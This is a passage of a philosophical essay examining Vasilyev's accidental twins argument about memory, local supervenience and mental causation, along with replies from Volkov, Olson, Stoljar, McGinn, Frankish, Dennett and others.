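Anton Kuznetsov (2016) considers Vasilyev's general approach the last remaining option for solving the problem of mental causation. He thinks the hardest task is to define local and non-local events without making the whole idea relative.

If we consider only Anna's body, the physical facts do not explain why she takes the juice, and we have to mention her desire. But if we consider a region large enough to include the remains of the orchard, the physical facts inside it may be sufficient. Whether her desire is needed to explain her behaviour would then depend on how much of the world we consider, which would be an odd result for a theory meant to show that desires really make a difference.

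Vasilyev's 2014 definition, which Beavitt quotes, might fix the boundary. On this definition, a mental state is local to a material system of spatially adjacent objects if that system generates the state. Since Anna's brain generates her desire, the relevant system is her brain, however widely we choose to look. But her brain does not determine what she wants, because Vera has an identical brain and a different desire. If the generating system must include everything that determines the content of the desire, it extends to the orchard, and the physical cause becomes local after all. Vasilyev needs a sense of "generate" in which the brain produces the desire while facts elsewhere help to determine which desire it is.

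Kuznetsov also holds that only conceptual arguments can challenge local interactionism. That seems too generous, because Vasilyev expects the local physical causes of behaviour to be incomplete in conscious brains. If neuroscientists traced an action in full detail and found that each step followed from the physical conditions in and around the brain, this would count heavily against him.

### Volkov's billiard tables

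In a 2015 article, Volkov objects that the twins argument, applied to the whole world, threatens global supervenience too. The present state of the world is a complex of events. If identical events can have different causes, this complex could have had a different past, and people with that past would have different memories. A world physically identical to ours could then contain different mental states. Global supervenience would fail along with local supervenience, and nothing physical would account for the difference between Anna and Vera.

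Vasilyev's defence relies on his claim that only local events can have a variety of possible causes. His example is a ball bouncing off the floor, which can happen in many ways. If we specify that it bounces two metres, the number of possible causes seems to shrink. In the 2021 exchange, Vasilyev and colleagues record his warning that this intuition may mislead us, like the intuition that there are more natural numbers than even numbers, although the two sets are the same size. He is still willing to grant that a completely specified event has only one possible cause. But only the state of the whole world is completely specified, so a brain state can still have several possible causes.

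Volkov replies that even if the number of causes shrinks, it need not shrink to one. He thinks adding more events should increase the number of possible pasts. If a player at a billiard table can pot the ball only off the left cushion or off the right, a ball in the pocket could have got there in two ways. If there are *n* such tables, each with its own player, and every ball ends up in a pocket, there are 2ⁿ possible histories. Ten tables allow 1,024.

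The calculation is correct, but the description of the tables is incomplete. A ball that comes off the left cushion leaves different marks on the cloth and makes different sounds from one that comes off the right, and the player may remember the shot. A full description of the desert would include all of this, and it might be compatible with only one history for each table. Volkov assumes that a description of the whole leaves several pasts possible for each part, and Vasilyev can reject that assumption.

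Vasilyev still has to show that the whole world has only one possible past. Volkov reports that Vasilyev also derives this from the belief in conformity. Volkov finds the inference far from obvious but declines to assess it, so he calls his own objection inconclusive. The inference does seem to fail, because the belief in conformity is only that if the same events happen again, the same consequences will follow. This doesn't exclude two different pasts that lead to the same present, which is exactly what Vasilyev says can happen with brains.

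Physics might fill the gap, because the known fundamental laws, leaving quantum measurement aside, are reversible, so a complete state of the world at one moment fixes its past as well as its future. Vasilyev could use this to answer Volkov, but he would then be relying on an empirical discovery as well as on the analysis of natural beliefs. The same physics would also make his non-local causes harder to accept, because in it influences travel from place to place, and nothing travels from the orchard to Anna's hand.

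## Physicalist objections and Vasilyev's replies

Vasilyev needs non-local causes only if Anna and Vera can have different memories while their brains match. Most of his critics accept that one brain state can have different histories and that memory tends to reflect the past, but they deny that physically identical people could therefore remember different things.

### Possible separately and possible together

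In the exchange between Vasilyev and colleagues, Olson accepts both premises but objects to the inference. It may be possible for it to rain in Moscow tomorrow, and also possible for it to stay dry all day, but it can't do both. Similarly, it may be possible for Anna and Vera to have the same brain state, and possible for them to have different memories, but not both at once. Vasilyev adds that their different pasts make different memories likely. Olson thinks this doesn't help, because a day can't be both rainy and dry even if rain is possible and a dry day is likely.

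Olson then shows that the same reasoning would lead to an absurd conclusion. People with different pasts tend to differ physically too. Anna might have a scar from falling out of an apple tree, and Vera might have bad teeth from drinking Coke. If Vasilyev's inference were valid, we could conclude that two people can be physically identical and physically different at the same time. The argument would be valid if the laws of nature guaranteed that very different pasts produce different memories, but Olson sees no reason to believe this. If an extraordinary coincidence can give two people with different pasts the same body, it can also give them the same memories.

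Stoljar asks whether the two people in the premise about memory are physical duplicates. If they are, the premise contradicts local supervenience, so nobody who accepts local supervenience will grant it. If they aren't, the premise is acceptable but irrelevant to duplicates. He compares the argument to one about colour. A sphere and a pyramid can be exactly the same shade of red, so objects of the same shade can have different shapes. A red sphere and a blue pyramid show that objects with different shapes can have different colours. It doesn't follow that two objects of exactly the same shade can have different colours.

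Vasilyev replies to Stoljar that his premise leaves open whether the two people are duplicates, and that only his conclusion states that they are. He replies to Olson that two possible states of affairs are also possible together unless one excludes the other. Rain excludes a dry day, but he sees no contradiction in two people having the same brain state and different memories, unless memories are brain states.

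Both answers assume that only a contradiction could rule this out. But Vasilyev is arguing about real possibility, and the laws of nature rule out many combinations that involve no contradiction. Suppose two sealed flasks of the same size contain the same amount of a thin gas, and one has spent the winter beside a stove and the other in a cellar. Flasks with different histories can have the same pressure, and they tend to have different temperatures. We can describe two such flasks with the same pressure and different temperatures without contradiction, but they can't exist, because once the volume and the amount of gas are fixed, the pressure determines the temperature.

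In everyday life we often assume that two things are possible together because nothing obvious prevents it. If some people are left-handed and some own dogs, there can be left-handed dog owners. This is sensible when we have no reason to suspect a law that connects the two. But Vasilyev and his critics disagree about whether a law connects brain states with memories.

### Where memories are kept

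McGinn questions how closely memory has to reflect the past. A man may seem to remember playing tennis yesterday because he did, but he could have the same impression if he had played two days ago, dreamt the game, or been given a drug. McGinn explains this by the similar state of the man's brain in each case. Memory usually matches what happened, but it would not if two different pasts led to the same brain state. McGinn finds it incredible that two identical brains could hold different memories, one of a life in Moscow and the other of a life in London.

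Vasilyev, who allows for false memories, replies that McGinn is assuming what he has to prove if he insists that the same mental image always requires the same brain state. But McGinn doesn't have to prove this, because Vasilyev claims that his premises refute local supervenience, and McGinn has described how they could be true together.

Ordinary memories can't show whether memory depends on the past itself or only on the past's effects on the brain. Anna's summers in the orchard changed her brain, so her memories would match her past either way. To find out, we need cases where a person's brain doesn't reflect her actual past.

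In 2013, Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues at MIT reported producing such a case in mice. They modified the animals so that cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, would respond to light if they had been active while the mouse explored a certain box. They later put the mouse in a different box and gave it electric shocks while using light to reactivate those cells. When they returned the mouse to the original box, where it had never received a shock, it froze in fear more than control animals did, so its behaviour matched the changes to its brain rather than its actual history in that box.

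The experiment can't show what the mice experienced, and it didn't compare animals with identical brains and different pasts. Vasilyev can also accept that interfering with a brain changes memory, since he thinks the brain produces consciousness. But the result supports McGinn's view that memory reflects the past only as long as the brain does.

Frankish makes the same point with an imaginary device. A tiny camera beside the eye takes pictures continuously and stores them on a drive in the user's skull. When the user says a date and time, the device projects the matching picture onto her retina. Two such devices could reach the same physical state through different histories, and each device's pictures tend to reflect its user's past. By Vasilyev's reasoning, two physically identical devices could therefore store different pictures. This is plainly false, because the pictures consist of patterns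 on the drive.

Volkov had already made this objection using a computer's hard disk, and Kuznetsov (2020) sets it out beside Vasilyev's argument in *Criticism of D.B. Volkov's Teleofunctional Solution to the Problem of Mental Causation*. A disk can reach its present state in different ways, and its file system records the order in which files changed. Nobody would conclude from this that two disks in the same state could contain different records. One might object that a computer's ones and zeros can mean many things, whereas a remembered scene has a definite content. Volkov suggests replacing the disk with a cassette or a strip of slide film, which is much harder to interpret in more than one way.

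Vasilyev concedes that his argument fails for purely physical systems. A device's records are part of the device, so identical devices must have identical records. He adds that it would also fail for people if their phenomenal states were identical with brain states. But he thinks it should work if they aren't, "or at least if we do not know that they are".

Lack of knowledge isn't enough, however. Frankish imagines someone who grew up with the camera but never learned how it works. She doesn't know that her pictures are physical, and she could use Vasilyev's argument to wrongly conclude that they don't depend on the physical state of anything in her head.

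Even if we knew that memories are distinct from brain states, we couldn't rule out local supervenience. Chalmers rejects the identity theory but accepts local supervenience as a law of nature, so he would expect any brain in Anna's state to come with her memories. Vasilyev's replies to Olson and Frankish address only the possibility that mental states are identical with physical ones. To answer Chalmers, Vasilyev would have to show that local supervenience is not a law of nature.

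Vasilyev uses an analogy to show that he doesn't simply assume that mind and brain are distinct. Every morning, we see a plump man enter the building across the road and a slim man leave. Every evening, the slim man enters and the plump man leaves. We conclude that two men work there in shifts. Someone might object that we have assumed there are two men, because it could be one man in disguise. But we inferred that there were two from the difference we saw, rather than assuming it.

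The analogy is a fair defence of inferring difference from appearances, but it supports dualism, the view that phenomenal states are not physical, rather than the accidental twins argument. We have seen that the two men look different, whereas nobody has seen two people with identical brains and different memories. We do observe that a person's memory seems to her very different from how her brain seems to a surgeon. Chalmers can accept this as evidence that the memory and the brain are two things and still hold that a law connects them.

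Vasilyev did argue directly against such a law in his 2009 book. He imagines two people with different pasts whose bodies gradually become identical. If local supervenience is true, their mental differences must disappear, and Vasilyev infers that they must forget whatever distinguished them. The more such twins a person has, the more she must forget. Only people without twins would be fully conscious, and someone with enough twins would be almost a zombie, even if she had never had contact with them.

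Volkov answers with a story about Dan, a businessman from Boston, and Phil, who was born in Beirut and plays the piano in a small restaurant. Their brains come to match, and when someone asks what they do, both reply that they are musicians. Dan has forgotten his years at the office, but he seems to remember jazz tunes and how to play them. He has a full mental life, though much of what he remembers is false. Vasilyev's conclusion follows only if converging twins lose memories without gaining any. If Vera's brain came to match Anna's, Anna could go on remembering the orchard while Vera began to misremember one.

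### Does memory feel like anything?

Vasilyev thinks human memory differs from a hard disk because our memories are phenomenal states. Volkov doubts this. He asks what it is like to remember three foreign languages, and whether it feels different from remembering four. While he writes an article he still remembers his life story, but this doesn't feel like anything either. Even Chalmers, who takes qualia seriously, classes memory as a psychological function, because we can easily imagine information being stored and used without any experience. Volkov accepts that recalling a summer afternoon may feel like something, but he argues that the feeling belongs to the act of recalling and not to the stored memory. If the remembered images existed all the time, it would be unclear who was experiencing them, and they would presumably vanish under anaesthesia.

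Vasilyev considers it too counterintuitive to deny that episodic memory is phenomenal. Loginov (2019) defends this view in more detail in *Dmitry Volkov's Bonhoefferian Physicalism*. He points out that Vasilyev's premise covers only memories that a person is currently recalling. Knowledge of languages is therefore irrelevant, and someone thinking over her life does seem to be in a phenomenal state.

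This rescues the premise but makes it hard to explain what happens between acts of recall. Suppose Anna and Vera are both in a dreamless sleep, with identical brains. When they wake, Anna pictures apple trees and Vera a cinema screen. While they slept, neither their brains nor their experiences differed, so whatever made them remember different things must have been outside them. Vasilyev's non-local physical facts would then have to produce the difference in memory when no mental difference yet existed. This is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that such facts influence behaviour only when a private mental state accompanies them. He could say that they produce memories in one way and behaviour in another, but he would need to explain both. Frankish and Volkov can say that the brain keeps the information overnight, and that sleepers with identical brains would wake with the same memories.

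Dennett objects to relying on the first-person point of view at all. He refers Vasilyev to his 1978 story "Where Am I?", in which surgeons remove Dennett's brain, keep it alive in a vat and connect it to his body by radio. A computer duplicates everything the brain does, and an unlabeled switch determines which one controls the body. Dennett can't tell from the inside which one is in control. He takes this to show that we have no privileged access to the causes of our own mental activity, and he thinks philosophers have wasted decades on qualia. He recommends functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of.

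Vasilyev doesn't see the parallel with his twins, but he admires the story and extends it. In his version, if surgeons connected one of your eyes and one of your ears to one remote body, and the other eye and ear to another, you would feel you were in two places at once and might even bump into yourself in the street. He concedes that such cases might cast doubt on the privacy of phenomenal states, which would help the identity theory, though not enough to outweigh the arguments against it.

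The narrator of Dennett's story goes on having experiences whichever way the switch points, so the story doesn't show that experiences don't exist. But it is more relevant to the twins than Vasilyev allows. Anna can tell by introspection what her memory of the orchard is like but not what it depends on, so introspection gives her no evidence that it depends on anything outside her brain.

Frankish suggests that introspection probably evolved to help us control ourselves and deal with other people. To do this, we need to recognise our mental states and respond to them, but we don't need to know that they are states of the brain. Dennett compares what introspection shows us to the icons on a computer screen, which let people use the machine by giving them a simplified and misleading picture of how it works. If introspection works this way, we could easily imagine memories varying independently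 of the brain even if this were impossible.

Frankish offers this only as a suggestion, and Vasilyev mentions it without discussing it in detail. Frankish's point about memory doesn't require feelings to be illusions, because someone can be right about how a memory feels without knowing what produces it. Vasilyev could reply that a feeling can't be an illusion, because seeming to be in pain already hurts, but that wouldn't answer the point. He also suspects that our natural beliefs have an evolutionary origin, so he has little reason to assume that introspection would reveal a physical basis for memory if there were one.

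### Who has to prove what

Vasilyev accuses McGinn of assuming local supervenience, while Stoljar thinks that one version of Vasilyev's premise assumes that it is false. Deviatko (2025) discusses a wider dispute of this kind in *Mind-Body Dualism and Asymmetry of Standards of Evidence*, arguing that philosophers of mind demand more from dualists than from physicalists, often citing Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Deviatko agrees that dualism is an extraordinary claim, since it adds something to the world that the natural sciences describe. But he thinks physicalists rely on philosophical premises that they don't defend with equal care.

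His main example is Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white laboratory. When she leaves and sees colours, she seems to learn something new, which suggests that some facts aren't physical. Jackson later rejected this conclusion. In Howard Robinson's reconstruction, Jackson reasoned that if the argument were sound and causal closure true, qualia would have no effects. He considered that untenable and thought the success of science obliges us to accept closure, so he decided that the argument must be mistaken.

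Deviatko points out that this doesn't identify the mistake. It relies on closure, which he regards as a metaphysical premise rather than an experimental result. E. J. Lowe thought that supporters of closure define "physical" circularly, and Swinburne thought that they generalise the conservation laws without justification. Deviatko doesn't consider these objections decisive. He concludes that it can be reasonable to set a higher standard for dualism because of its disadvantages, as long as physicalists acknowledge that their own assumptions need defending.

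Local interactionism offers another solution to Jackson's difficulty. If Vasilyev's account of causal relevance works, Jackson could have accepted both closure and the argument about Mary without treating qualia as causally irrelevant.

Deviatko's complaint is less useful against the critics of the accidental twins argument. Olson and Stoljar don't rely on closure or physicalism, and Chalmers accepts local supervenience as a dualist. They ask only that Vasilyev's conclusion follow from his premises, a fair demand of any argument. Philosophers who want to use local supervenience as a premise should say more in its defence, but it can be true even if few people have argued for it. Stoljar notes that neuroscience arguably rests on it. A researcher who links a kind of experience to a kind of brain activity expects the link to hold in other people with the same activity, whatever their personal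 histories.

Another objection is that local interactionism requires non-physical states, as well as physical causes that influence a brain from a distance in some unknown way. This would be easier to accept if no other theory could explain how mental states affect behaviour, but there are competing theories. Dubrovsky (2025), in *On the Concepts of Mental Causation and Informational Causation*, treats mental causation as a kind of informational causation, in which the effect depends on what a signal means within a system and not on the physical properties of its carrier. A conditioned reflex is a simple example, since the animal's response depends on an association it has learned.

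Volkov offers an alternative. He imagines a collector who receives two physically identical books, a first edition and a copy. The collector knows their histories, keeps the first edition and sends the copy back. Volkov concludes that a property such as being a first edition can make a causal difference even though it isn't one of the book's own physical features, and he thinks mental properties work in a similar way.

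Kuznetsov objects that the collector's knowledge alone explains why he treats the books differently, since he wouldn't do so if he didn't know which was the first edition. Kuznetsov holds that only a cause's local properties can be causally relevant, and he thinks Vasilyev's theory has an advantage here because it includes local mental states, which transmit the influence of non-local physical facts. But if Anna's desire transmits an influence from the orchard to her hand, it is a link in the causal chain, and Vasilyev denies that it is.
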